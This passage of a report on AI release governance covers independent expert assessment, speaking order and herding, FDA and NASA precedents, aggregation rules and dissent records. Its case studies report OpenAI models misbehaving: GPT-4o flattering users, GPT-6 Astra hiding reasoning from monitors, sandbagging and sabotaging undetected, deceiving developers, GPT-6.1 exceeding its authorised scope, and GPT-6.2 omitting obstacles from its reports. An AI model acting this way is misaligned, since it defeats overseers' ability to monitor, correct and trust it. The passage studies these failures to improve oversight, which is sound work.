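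The article can't show that the companies' procedures missed these doubts. Mills describes her sources as familiar with "internal debates", so at least some of the disagreement had come up inside the companies. The models were also still unreleased, as one would expect if leaders had taken the objections seriously, although they might have held the models back for other reasons.

The article doesn't show that a procedure missed a doubt, because it doesn't compare what each person told the reporter with what they had told the company, or establish whether that reached the decision-maker. It also doesn't give the number of sources who were current employees with a role in release decisions, or the number of their colleagues who disagreed with them. Two dozen people could be most of a safety team or a tiny fraction of the staff at two large companies.

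Like the coordinator, a reporter who protects her sources holds their judgments in confidence. She knows who they are, can question them and can tell readers that others share their doubts. But she chooses whom to call and what to print, and people content with a decision have little reason to talk to her. The sources' complaint that executives are out of touch is still a warning, because people who believe this will expect little from an internal form.

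Public statements under a person's own name have a different bias. According to Mills, Anthropic's alignment lead wrote in September that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. He was quoting an essay by his chief executive, so he had much less to fear than someone who wanted to stop a launch that the chief executive supported. A company therefore can't use warnings that agree with its chief executive to judge how freely its staff speak.

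OpenAI or Anthropic could find out how widespread the doubts are by asking several hundred technical employees whether they think its most capable unreleased model is safe enough to release. A computer would record some answers as "concerned" at random, as the researchers did in Bangladesh, so that anyone recorded as concerned would have an excuse. With 300 respondents and a one-in-four chance of each answer being forced to "concerned", an estimate that 25% of employees were really concerned would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points. If an outside organisation ran the poll and published the result, the board could compare it with what executives had said.

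## Running the discussion so that disagreement survives it

The panel of seven meets for two hours on the fourth day, after everyone has written two rounds of answers. The hacker can tell the engineer why he trusts the filter less, and the virologist can correct the biologist about a laboratory step. But if the chief scientist opens by saying that she is comfortable with the release, as she did in the invented case, some of the others might drop doubts they have already put on paper. The chief executive could see from the written answers that people had changed their minds, but he would not hear the arguments they held back.

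### An order for the meeting

Suppose the four answers to the filter question are 10%, 20%, 25% and 60%. The 60% comes from the hacker, who has corrected his earlier misreading of the question. The coordinator could run the meeting in this order:

1. She shows the four answers side by side without names, then does the same for the biology question.
2. She reads out the reasons behind the lowest and highest answers and gives each side the same amount of time. Anyone may add to either side, and the authors can identify themselves if they like.
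3. The panel examines the evidence on which the two sides differ. She asks who has seen the original records and what result would change people's minds.
4. The chief executive speaks last. He asks questions but keeps his own view to himself.
5. Everyone writes a final answer alone, with a reason for any change, before leaving the room.

In an ordinary meeting, the hacker would have to defend his 60% against three people, while nobody asked the person who estimated 10% to explain. In the second step, both have to explain their estimates. The low estimate may turn out to rest on a plan to repair the filter within a day of any attack, and the other three could then examine that plan.

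The chief executive can reveal his opinion by how he phrases a question. If he asks "What would make you comfortable with Thursday?", the panel learns that he wants to launch on Thursday. He could ask about the same doubts without revealing a preference by saying "What would you test if you had two more weeks?" If he finds this difficult, he could stay away for the first 90 minutes and then read the coordinator's notes before asking anything.

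The coordinator shouldn't try to get the panel to agree. Stelmakh and colleagues cite an earlier study in which reviewers judged the quality of medical care in pairs. Discussion made the two members of a pair agree more with each other, but it did not make them agree more with reviewers from other pairs. If discussion had been leading reviewers to the right answer, different pairs should have agreed more too.

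### Should juniors speak first?

An old way to limit deference is to let the least senior people speak first. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001), in *Information aggregation in debate*, trace it to the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which heard the lesser judges first in capital cases so that they would not have to contradict the chief judge. Similarly, the US Articles of War of 1806 required members of a court martial to vote beginning with "the youngest in commission", and many councils of war by custom heard the most junior officer first.

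US Supreme Court justices used to discuss a case from the most senior to the most junior and then vote in reverse order, reportedly to protect junior justices from pressure. According to a 1992 reference book quoted by Ottaviani and Sørensen, the justices' opening comments later came to reveal their votes, so a separate vote was usually unnecessary. Voting first does little to protect juniors if they have just heard how every senior colleague intends to vote.

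Ottaviani and Sørensen built a mathematical model to find the best speaking order. Each expert has a private reading of the evidence, speaks once and cares only about seeming well informed. An expert whose reading is "unsafe" will say so if her reading is at least as likely to be right as the view that has formed by the time she speaks. If the earlier speakers have made "safe" much more likely, she thinks her reading is probably wrong and says "safe" to protect her reputation. The listeners know she would say "safe" whatever her reading was, so they learn nothing from her.

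The rule is easiest to apply with odds. An expert who is right with probability r has odds of r to 1 − r. She reports her own reading only if the odds built up by earlier speakers are no greater than hers in either direction. Each honest report multiplies or divides the accumulated odds by the speaker's own.

In the earlier example, the panel has one senior who is right 85% of the time (odds of 5.7 to 1) and six juniors who are each right 70% of the time (2.3 to 1). If the senior speaks first, every junior follows her. If the juniors speak first and the first two agree, their combined odds reach 5.4 to 1 and the other four copy them. The senior can still contradict them because her odds are slightly higher, and the decision then goes her way. Her opinion also decides if the juniors' honest reports cancel out. The panel is therefore right exactly as often as she is, whether she speaks first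 or last.

| When the senior speaks | How often the panel is right |
|---|---|
| First | 85% |
| Third | 88.5% |
| Fifth | 89.1% |
| Last | 85% |
| Nobody hears anyone else first | 90.4% |

This panel does best when the senior speaks fifth. If she contradicts two juniors who agreed, the odds return almost to even, and the two juniors who have not yet spoken can give their own readings. But the best order depends on small differences in ability. If the senior were right 84% of the time instead of 85%, her odds would be 5.25 to 1, and she too would defer to two juniors who agreed.

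Ottaviani and Sørensen found that no single order is best for every committee. With five or more experts of nearly equal ability, there may be no order that brings out everything the decision-maker needs. Replacing one expert with a better one can lead to worse decisions, because more of the people who speak afterwards defer to the better expert. *Information aggregation and the order of speech*, which uses a related model with two experts, concludes that speaking in order of seniority generally works better than the reverse, and that letting the experts choose when to speak works better than either.

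If "safe" and "unsafe" seem equally likely at the start, the experts in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model do best by answering simultaneously. This is less clear if everyone already leans one way. Suppose the company's last five models caused no trouble, so the panel starts out 80% sure that the new one is safe. A junior who reads the evidence as unsafe would not report that, even on a written form, because the starting odds of 4 to 1 outweigh the 2.3 to 1 from her own reading. The senior would still report an "unsafe" reading, because hers carries odds of 5.7 to 1. If the junior heard that report first, she would put the odds at 1.4 to 1 that the model is unsafe, and would be willing to give her own reading.

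A company can reduce this problem, while still collecting separate answers, by asking experts for evidence as well as a verdict. The experts in the theoretical model can only say "safe" or "unsafe", and they can't prove anything. But the biologist can write that she expects the AI to be safe but is worried by three of its answers, and she can attach those answers. She then risks less of her reputation, and her colleagues can check whether she is right. Asking for evidence is probably more important for a release panel than finding the perfect speaking order.

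### Drug committees that stopped voting in turn

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ran something close to an experiment on expert voting. When it finds a drug hard to judge, it can ask a committee of outside experts to discuss the evidence in public for a day and then vote on questions such as whether the drug is safe. The FDA makes the final decision. Until the summer of 2007, members voted aloud in turn, often explaining their votes. At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, the first member to vote said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

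Since then, members have voted at the same time, at first by raising their hands and later by pressing buttons. Each member announces and explains their vote only afterwards. Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, quote the FDA's two main reasons for the change: early votes might create momentum, and a comment made during the voting might change how later members understood the question. The reform changed what members heard before voting, but their votes remained public.

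*Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) analysed 10,466 votes on 813 questions from before and after the change. Votes were unanimous on 48% of questions when members voted in turn, and on 29% when they voted simultaneously. The difference alone doesn't prove that members copied each other, since the later drugs might have been harder to judge.

Newham and Midjord used a statistical model to separate copying from honest agreement. In the model, some members vote only on their own reading of the evidence, and others also consider the votes before theirs. The simultaneous votes helped them estimate how well members judged drugs when they couldn't see anyone else's vote, and the order of the votes cast in turn helped them estimate how many members were open to influence. They estimated that about half were, but that only about 9% of the votes cast in turn were herd votes, meaning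 the member would have voted differently without seeing the earlier votes.

Voting in turn can make a committee look far more united than it is. In one simulation, it raised the share of unanimous votes from 9% to 25%. The same study estimated that 55% of temporary members were open to influence, compared with 38% of regular members. An AI company might see the same pattern if it brings in a virologist for one release to join a group that meets every month.

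These estimates depend on the model's assumptions. Newham and Midjord assume that a member's place in the voting order is unrelated to their opinion, which is plausible because the order followed the seating plan and they found no link between it and members' observable characteristics. They also assume that members' own readings are independent of one another, given the true answer. That is harder to accept after a day of shared discussion, because an eloquent but mistaken speaker could mislead ten people before anyone votes. Urfalino and Costa also point out that the FDA tightened its conflict-of-interest rules at about the same time, so the committees may have changed in other ways.

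*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* analyzes the transcripts of 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016 and offers a different explanation for much of the change. After the FDA introduced simultaneous voting, members discussed a wider range of subjects, as measured by software that compared the meanings of their words. They also shared the speaking time more equally and directed more of their questions to each other. The broader discussions statistically accounted for slightly more than half of the fall in unanimous votes. The researchers suggest that people who can't watch their colleagues vote have more reason to find out beforehand what those colleagues know.

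The drugs the committees recommended also seem to have caused fewer problems after the change. The manufacturers or the FDA later withdrew 6 of the 70 approved drugs from the earlier period and 5 of the 145 from the later one. Among drugs first sold without the FDA's most serious safety warning, 14 of 43 from the earlier period later received it, compared with 6 of 68 from the later one. The committees recommended about the same share of drugs in both periods, so they hadn't simply become more cautious.

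This is encouraging but far from conclusive. All the committees changed their voting at once, so the researchers had no comparison group. The dangers of the newer drugs had also had less time to emerge. When the researchers allowed for this, the fall in new warnings remained statistically significant but the fall in withdrawals did not.

A company could copy the procedure with almost no extra work. The coordinator should announce before the discussion that everyone will write a final answer alone at the end, so each person has a reason to ask questions while the experts are still in the room.

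Each assessor's final page can include a probability, a reason and advice on the release, so the company doesn't need to copy the FDA's yes-or-no questions. The chief executive then gets the details of the discussion as well as a clear answer. Pink Sheet's *No Vote, No Mandate?* reports that FDA Commissioner Califf proposed moving away from "gladiator votes" on a single question and paying more attention to the discussion.

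### Does the first speaker matter?

Simultaneous voting doesn't stop someone from dominating the discussion beforehand. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined meetings of an FDA panel on heart and circulatory devices between 1997 and 2005 in which at least one member voted against the majority. Members whose seats had them speak later were more likely to end up in the minority, whether the panel voted in turn or simultaneously.

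One possible explanation is that early speakers win over some of the people after them. Their side then tends to become the majority, and anyone who still disagrees is likely to be a later speaker. But nobody assigned the seats at random, so people in the later seats may have differed in other ways.

The machine-learning conference trial is stronger evidence on this point, and it found no sign that the first speaker swayed the outcome. Stelmakh and colleagues asked a reviewer at one extreme to begin and then asked the one at the other extreme to contribute, which resembles the second step of the meeting order. They chose borderline papers on which reviewers disagreed, because they expected any effect to be largest there.

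Their failure to find herding counts against a strict speaking order for people who have already written down their views. A coordinator could toss a coin to decide whether to begin with the 10% or the 60%. However, the reviewers communicated through a website and could easily ignore the discussion. At another large conference, reviewers posted a message in only 30% of the cases where they could have. An assessor sitting opposite the chief scientist can't ignore her so easily, so it still makes sense for her not to speak first.

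### Facts that only one person knows

A group can also fail without any pressure from a senior colleague, because people tend to talk about what they all know. Suppose each of the seven assessors has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. If everyone knows a fact, the chance that at least one person mentions it is:

1 − 0.7⁷ ≈ 0.92

If only the hacker knows a fact, the chance that it comes up is 30%. A fact that everyone knows is also more likely to come up again, because six other people can confirm it. People may even enjoy discussing it more. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* cites research suggesting that talking about shared knowledge makes group members think better of each other.

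*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) reports the classic experiment on this problem. Groups of four students chose between three imaginary candidates for student president. When every member had read all the information, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. In other groups, the researchers divided the information so that each member saw only some of the best candidate's strengths. The members could have pooled all the information by talking, but fewer than a quarter of these groups chose him.

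A release panel could make the same kind of mistake. All seven assessors know that the model scored below the danger threshold and that the filter stopped the company's testers for a week. Only the biologist knows that the test left out the hardest laboratory steps, and only the hacker knows that criminals already sell a tool that automates one of the attacks that nearly worked. If the panel spends most of the meeting on the reassuring facts, it may never consider the two worrying ones together.

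On the third day, before the meeting, the coordinator could ask each assessor to list up to three things they know that others on the panel probably don't. She would put the lists on the sheet and start the third step with them, before anyone returned to the familiar test scores. The lists might reveal who wrote them, so if a fact is also in the file, she should let the assessor ask her to present it as coming from there.

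Disagreement also seems to help people find these hidden facts. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) gave 135 groups of three people a choice between four job candidates. Again, the members could identify the best candidate only by combining what each of them knew. When all three initially preferred the same wrong candidate, they hardly ever found the right one. Groups whose members disagreed had more thorough discussions and found the right candidate more often, even if none of them had preferred that candidate at first. They did better still if one of them had.

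The coordinator should therefore treat the gap between 10% and 60% as useful and not try to narrow it before the meeting. These experiments used invented candidates with a known best answer, and nobody's career was at stake. A disagreement about a real release may have no clear best answer, but the panel is still more likely to learn what the hacker knows if someone sees his 60% and asks about it.

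### Real and assigned dissenters

When every answer on the sheet is reassuring, a company may be tempted to appoint a *devil's advocate*, someone who argues against the prevailing view whatever they believe. The psychologist Irving Janis recommended this to protect against *groupthink*, the tendency of close-knit groups to suppress disagreement for the sake of unity.

The evidence suggests that a devil's advocate is a poor substitute for someone who really disagrees. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups that contained a sincere dissenter with groups that used one of three versions of a devil's advocate. The groups with the sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than any of the others. *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent* (Nemeth and other colleagues, 2001) found that a devil's advocate tended to make people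 think of more arguments for what they already believed.

This could happen on a release panel. If the chief scientist asks a junior engineer to argue against the launch for ten minutes, everyone knows that he will stop when the time is up. They can answer him without wondering whether he is right, and then feel that they have dealt with the objections. But a sincere objector won't be satisfied until someone gives her a good answer.

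A company that has chosen assessors with different employers, methods and evidence is more likely to have a real dissenter on the panel. If the panel has none, the coordinator could invite an outsider who has publicly criticised the company's tests, or ask the two assessors with the highest estimates of risk to speak first. If there is no time, a devil's advocate may still be better than nothing, because he might find a fact that nobody else has mentioned. But the chief executive shouldn't conclude that the panel has tested the case for release just because someone was assigned to argue against it.

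### The night before Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle, argued in a teleconference that NASA should not launch Challenger the next morning. Thiokol's staff were in Utah, and NASA's managers were in Alabama and at the launch site in Florida. The *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission report, describes the teleconference in detail.

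The forecast was for a night well below freezing. The engineers feared that the rubber rings sealing the booster joints would be too stiff in the cold to stop hot gas from escaping. On the coldest earlier launch, when the rings were at 53°F (12°C), gas had got past some of them and left soot behind. Engineers Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson explained the danger, and Thiokol recommended that NASA not launch unless the rings were at least 53°F.

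NASA's managers objected before Thiokol had settled on its final position. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, disputed the engineers' reasoning and asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager, said he was appalled by the recommendation, though he added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy was entitled to question the data, and the third step of the meeting order would have invited him to, but he and Hardy also made clear what answer Thiokol's most important customer wanted. The rule that the decision-maker speaks last, and only asks questions, would have applied here.

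The panel's examination of the evidence would have applied too. Much of the argument concerned earlier flights on which the rings had been damaged. One of these flights was at 75°F, so cold didn't seem to explain the damage. The Commission later added the flights without damage to the comparison. The rings had shown signs of damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. Thiokol and NASA had these records between them, but nobody put them together during the call.

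Thiokol then asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the break lasted about half an hour. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and Thompson argued against the launch again but gave up when they saw they weren't changing anyone's mind. Mason told Robert Lund, the vice-president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason then polled only the managers, and nobody asked the engineers for their final opinion. All four managers, including Lund, supported the launch.

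When Thiokol rejoined the call, one of its managers read out a recommendation to launch. A NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed or wanted to comment, and nobody spoke. Someone who knew only of that silence could easily have thought the engineers had changed their minds. In the last step of the meeting order, everyone who gave a first answer writes a final one. Boisjoly and Thompson would then have answered the question that Mason put only to the managers.

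Jesse Moore, the head of NASA's shuttle programme in Washington, and Arnold Aldrich, who managed the programme in Houston, had the final say over the launch. Neither knew that Thiokol had first recommended against launching below 53°F, or that its engineers still objected after their managers had changed position. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

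The Commission thought it highly unlikely that these officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. But it was judging after the accident, when everyone knew which of the many worries about the shuttle had proved fatal. On the night itself, Moore and Aldrich might have heard the engineers' objection and the managers' answer and launched anyway.

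## Making the decision, recording dissent and checking the procedure

On the fifth day, the coordinator gives the chief executive the panel's final answers. Suppose all seven assessors also estimated the chance that the company, if it releases the model, will have to withdraw it within six months because of a serious safety incident, as defined in the file. Their estimates were 1%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 30%. The company has promised not to release any model for which the panel puts this chance above 5%. Whether this model passes depends on how the chief executive combines the seven estimates.

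### Seven answers and a 5% limit

| Rule | Combined answer | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Median (the middle answer) | 2% | Yes |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 3.0% | Yes |
| Mean | 6.3% | No |

To find the geometric mean of the odds, the coordinator converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p). She multiplies the seven odds together and takes the seventh root, which gives 0.0313. She then converts this back into a probability, 0.0313 / 1.0313, or 3.0%.

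One careless or stubborn person can't move the median far, but the median can also hide a serious warning, since it would still be 2% if the highest answer were 99%. The mean is the right choice if one of the seven assessors has understood the danger correctly and nobody can tell which one. With the geometric mean of the odds, a new test result that halves everyone's odds also halves the combined odds, so it makes no difference whether the coordinator combines the answers before or after the test, which isn't true of the mean.

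Since all three rules are defensible, a chief executive who sees the answers first can pick the one that allows the launch and sincerely believe he chose it on its merits. The coordinator should therefore write down the rule before anyone answers, along with the limit, which round of answers counts, whether some assessors count more than others, and what happens if one doesn't reply. The chief executive can still release a model that fails, but then he has to say he is overriding the rule.

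Whatever the rule, somebody has to investigate the 30% answer. The other six answers average 2.3%, so if the chief executive thinks there is more than about a 10% chance that the outlier is right, the overall risk is above the limit.

Suppose the 30% came from the hacker. He may have misread the question, and if he corrects his answer to 3%, the mean drops to 2.4%. He may know something the others don't, in which case they should see his evidence and answer again. Or he may have the same evidence as everyone else and judge it differently, in which case the 30% should stay. The coordinator should question the two people who wrote 1% just as closely.

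### Averages, vetoes and second reviews

A company could avoid combining numbers by giving every assessor a veto. Suppose each of the seven would object to a dangerous model 40% of the time and to a safe one 5% of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated. The veto would then block 97% of dangerous models, but also 30% of safe ones. If the company blocked a release only when a majority objected, it would almost never block a safe model but would release most of the dangerous ones.

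A required second review falls between the two. If one expert objects in writing, a new reviewer examines the evidence and decides whether the release must wait. Suppose this reviewer stops 80% of the dangerous models she reviews and 10% of the safe ones.

| Rule | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| A majority must object | 29% | Less than 0.1% |
| Any assessor can veto | 97% | 30% |
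| One objection leads to a second review | 78% | 3% |

The best rule depends on how bad it is to release a dangerous model compared with delaying a safe one. If a dangerous model could kill thousands of people, a company might accept delaying three safe models in ten. In practice, a veto would catch fewer dangerous models than the table suggests, because the assessors' mistakes are usually related.

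The rule also affects how people answer. An assessor with a veto knows that everyone will blame her for the delay, so she may use it less often than she should. Leadership may also avoid appointing anyone who seems likely to use it. Averaging spreads the responsibility but gives assessors a reason to exaggerate. If the hacker believed 10% but wrote 30% to stop the launch, he would raise the mean from 3.4% to 6.3%.

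A second review is probably the best of the three for most releases. The person who objects only has to give a reason, which is easier than stopping a launch alone, and the company loses a few days instead of the whole release. The reviewer should come from outside the launch team, start from the original evidence and write her own judgment before she reads the panel's. The company should schedule time for this in advance, because a reviewer who starts the night before a launch will be under great pressure to approve it.

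### What to write down

A *dissent record* is a written account of who disagreed, on what grounds, and how the decision-maker answered. For the biologist in the invented case, it might read:

> **Objection:** The biology test leaves out the hardest laboratory steps, so we can learn little about them from the low score. I would wait for a three-week trial in which 20 beginners attempt those steps with the model's help. I would support the release if none of them succeeded.
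>
> **Answer:** I accept that the test has this gap. I am releasing the model because neither team of hired attackers has got past the filter. The trial will start on Monday, and if anyone succeeds, we will turn off the model's help with laboratory work that day.

The chief executive has disagreed with her, but she can see that he understood her objection, and he has said what would change his mind. If the trial goes badly, he can't easily claim that nobody warned him. The record also protects him if the trial goes well, because he can show he had a reason for going ahead.

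The biologist should check the record's wording before anyone files it. If she gave her judgment in confidence, the coordinator can replace her name with a code. The coordinator should also send a copy directly to the board's safety committee before the release, so that the committee doesn't depend on the chief executive to report objections to his own decision.

### Formal dissent at NASA

NASA's rules for managing its space programmes let staff agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or disagree and file a formal dissent. The second option is useful because it lets someone put a doubt on record without starting a dispute.

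A formal dissent goes to a higher level of management. The two sides write a joint memorandum that sets out the facts they agree on and each side's position, reasons and recommendation. The manager who decides must give the dissenter a written answer, which becomes part of the project's record. A dissenter who is still unhappy can appeal all the way to the head of the agency. If time is short, the two sides can present the case in person and do the paperwork afterwards.

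With a rule like this, the Thiokol engineers' objection could have reached the officials who had the final say on the night before the Challenger launch. But engineers must also be willing to use the rule. During the shuttle Columbia's last flight in 2003, a piece of foam struck the wing. The NASA engineer Rodney Rocha wrote an email urging managers to obtain images of the damage, but he never sent it. He later told investigators that he hadn't wanted to jump the chain of command. Columbia broke up on its return, and all seven astronauts died.

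Three years later, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, openly recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had fixed another foam problem. The head of the agency, Michael Griffin, heard their reasons and decided to launch. Neither man appealed, because the crew could have sheltered on the International Space Station if foam had damaged the shuttle. Everyone knew who had objected, why, and who had taken responsibility for the decision. Discovery returned safely, though that doesn't prove Griffin was right. Scolese and O'Connor were two of the most senior people in the agency, so their example is weak evidence that a junior engineer would have felt able to do the same.

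### Differing opinions at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a similar route called a *differing professional opinion*. An employee who disagrees with an official position on a technical matter submits the reasons in writing. A small panel that had no part in the original decision reviews them, and the employee can suggest names for one of its seats. The panel reports to a senior manager, whose decision the employee can appeal.

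Michael Peck, who had been the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used this route in 2013. He argued that the plant should shut down until its operator could show that the equipment would survive an earthquake on newly studied faults. The Associated Press published the story in August 2014, while the NRC was still reviewing the matter, and in September the NRC rejected his appeal. Peck got a review and a written answer, but the process took more than a year, and the plant kept running. An AI company with five days before a launch would need a much faster version.

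In 2016 seven NRC engineers were worried about an electrical fault that could disable safety equipment. They bypassed the internal routes and petitioned their own agency as private citizens, under a rule open to any member of the public. They may have lost faith in the internal process, or they may have wanted a formal answer that the agency had to give in public.

These cases show that staff do use formal routes, but not how often they stay silent instead. A count of formal dissents wouldn't show that either, because a year without any could mean that staff are satisfied or that they are afraid. A company that collects separate judgments can learn more by comparing how many assessors recorded serious doubts with how many filed a dissent. If twelve recorded serious doubts during the year and none filed a dissent, the company should find out what happened to those doubts.

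### Whether OpenAI's staff would use such a route

The dispute over the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed suggests how easily staff can lose their employer's trust. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Mikita Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. Tomek Korbak said OpenAI blamed the way he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he pointed out that talking to METR was his job, because he had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

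OpenAI denies dismissing the researchers for raising concerns. According to Financial Express, the company said an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. OpenAI may have kept the details private for good reasons, such as protecting confidential information or the researchers themselves.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni say in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak and no longer know what is allowed. The three have just lost their jobs, so they are not neutral witnesses to the mood of those who stayed. But colleagues who can't see the evidence can't tell whether someone was dismissed for leaking or for dissent. A company could reduce this fear without publishing anything. Before it dismisses anyone who has recently objected to a release, it could show the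 evidence to the board's safety committee, and it could tell staff that the committee always checks.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, even when they were angry, impulsive or wrong. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

In an account published that May, OpenAI explained why it had released the update and said the decision was wrong. Its automated tests had looked good, and so had trials in which a small share of users tried the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test and trial results.

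OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged flattery, and that some were more worried about changes in tone and style. But in November 2025, after interviewing employees, The New York Times reported that a team responsible for the model's behaviour had said the new version seemed off and was too eager to validate users. It also reported that staff had discussed the problem before the launch. Both accounts could be true if people talked about flattery among themselves but didn't write it on a test form.

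OpenAI's account doesn't name the person who made the decision. It also leaves out how many testers were uneasy and whether the decision-maker read their comments or heard about them from someone else. Flattery isn't one of the dangers the Preparedness Framework tracks, so the decision may never have gone to the Safety Advisory Group.

The testers were at a disadvantage because they could offer only a feeling against a table of results. OpenAI could have asked each of them to estimate the chance that it would have to withdraw the update within two weeks, then put their answers in the same table. A median of 30% would have been hard to ignore. OpenAI had no test for flattery at the time, so it should have given more weight to the testers, who were its only source of evidence on the subject. It later promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a launch, even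 when the measurements look good.

### Clearing GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, four weeks after concluding that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking ability in the model. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached that level. In one assessment by OpenAI's own experts, the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the computer. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen the safeguards, and that these now sufficiently minimised the risk.

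OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that an internal report on the safeguards informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, and that leadership then judged the safeguards sufficient for a public launch. The group and leadership therefore reached the same conclusion. But OpenAI doesn't say in that statement whether the group was unanimous, what its members thought before they met, or whether anyone asked for more time.

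The evidence allowed for reasonable disagreement. OpenAI had set traps to test whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra set off about half as many serious alarms as Sol.

However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the launch, acknowledges that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. The company watches for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Astra had more control than Sol over what it wrote there and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to do badly on a test without being noticed, it succeeded. It could also sometimes carry out sabotage without alerting the monitors.

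An assessor could argue that the good results outweigh the weaker monitoring, because Astra evaded the monitors mainly when testers told it to. Another could argue that the weaker monitoring makes the good results less convincing, since a model that recognises a trap may avoid it for the wrong reason. On 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI expanded the system card's discussion of these limits, adding that the absence of observed failures didn't establish that the model was reliable in other settings. An auditor would want to know whether anyone had made this point to the advisory group before the launch, and how the group had responded.

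Later that month the UK AI Security Institute published tests in which Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that it invented identities to deceive software developers. The model often seemed to realise it was in a simulation, so the tests don't show how it would behave in the real world. They also don't show that the advisory group judged badly on the evidence it had in early September.

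Korbak came closest to objecting publicly. He had worked on finding out why Astra and similar models had become harder to monitor, and he says he had raised concerns about the loss of monitoring for months. He hasn't said in the published letter or posts that he opposed the release, and he may have worried about the trend but still thought Astra was safe enough. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that several senior safety staff, including Johannes Heidecke and Sandhini Agarwal, had also left OpenAI by mid-August. We can't infer from their departures what they thought of Astra.

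OpenAI published only a summary of its safeguards report because the full version could help attackers. That is sensible, but attackers would gain nothing from learning, for example, that the advisory group voted six to two or that one member wanted another month of tests on the monitors.

### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done. The model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The Wall Street Journal's report did not name them, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

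Jain described a trade-off in the new model, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task got hard, but it sometimes carried on without asking permission or used outside tools when that was unsafe. An executive who saw only the persistence results would have wanted to launch it.

OpenAI made this decision a day before its annual developer conference, when a new model would have been especially welcome. Jackson credits the company for it but argues that no private company should make such decisions alone. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up a launch for safety.

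The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence that OpenAI listens to dissent. Some people were uneasy about GPT-4o despite its good results, but Astra's results were bad, so nobody had to trust a lone objector over them. Jain explained the decision in public, but press reports don't establish whether Jain, the advisory group or the chief executive made it, or whether anyone argued for releasing the model. Anyone who did would have been the dissenter in this case, and their reasons belong in the record too.

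OpenAI's next release raises a question about the standard it applied. The company launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after it dropped GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). According to OpenAI's safety document, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when it reported on its work.

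That sounds like one of the two faults for which OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1. The new model may well have had a much milder form of it, and leaving out an obstacle is less serious than lying about an action. But an outsider can't verify this, because OpenAI hasn't published a score that GPT-6.1 failed and GPT-6.2 passed. If the company had written down the required score before testing either model, an auditor could check in a few minutes whether it had applied the same standard to both.

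### Checks that an auditor could run

A company can follow every step of this procedure and still get seven assessments that repeat the chief scientist's opinion. An auditor can look for signs of this in the written judgments.

She could start by comparing the first and final answers. If the first answers ranged from 2% to 40% and the final ones from 2% to 4%, she should read the reasons for each change. "The virologist showed me that I had misread two answers" is a good reason, but "I defer to colleagues with more experience" is not, at least from someone the company asked for a separate opinion.

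She could then calculate the weight of advice, which measures how far each person moved towards the senior voice. If an assessor first wrote 10%, the chief scientist wrote 2% and the assessor ended at 4%, it is:

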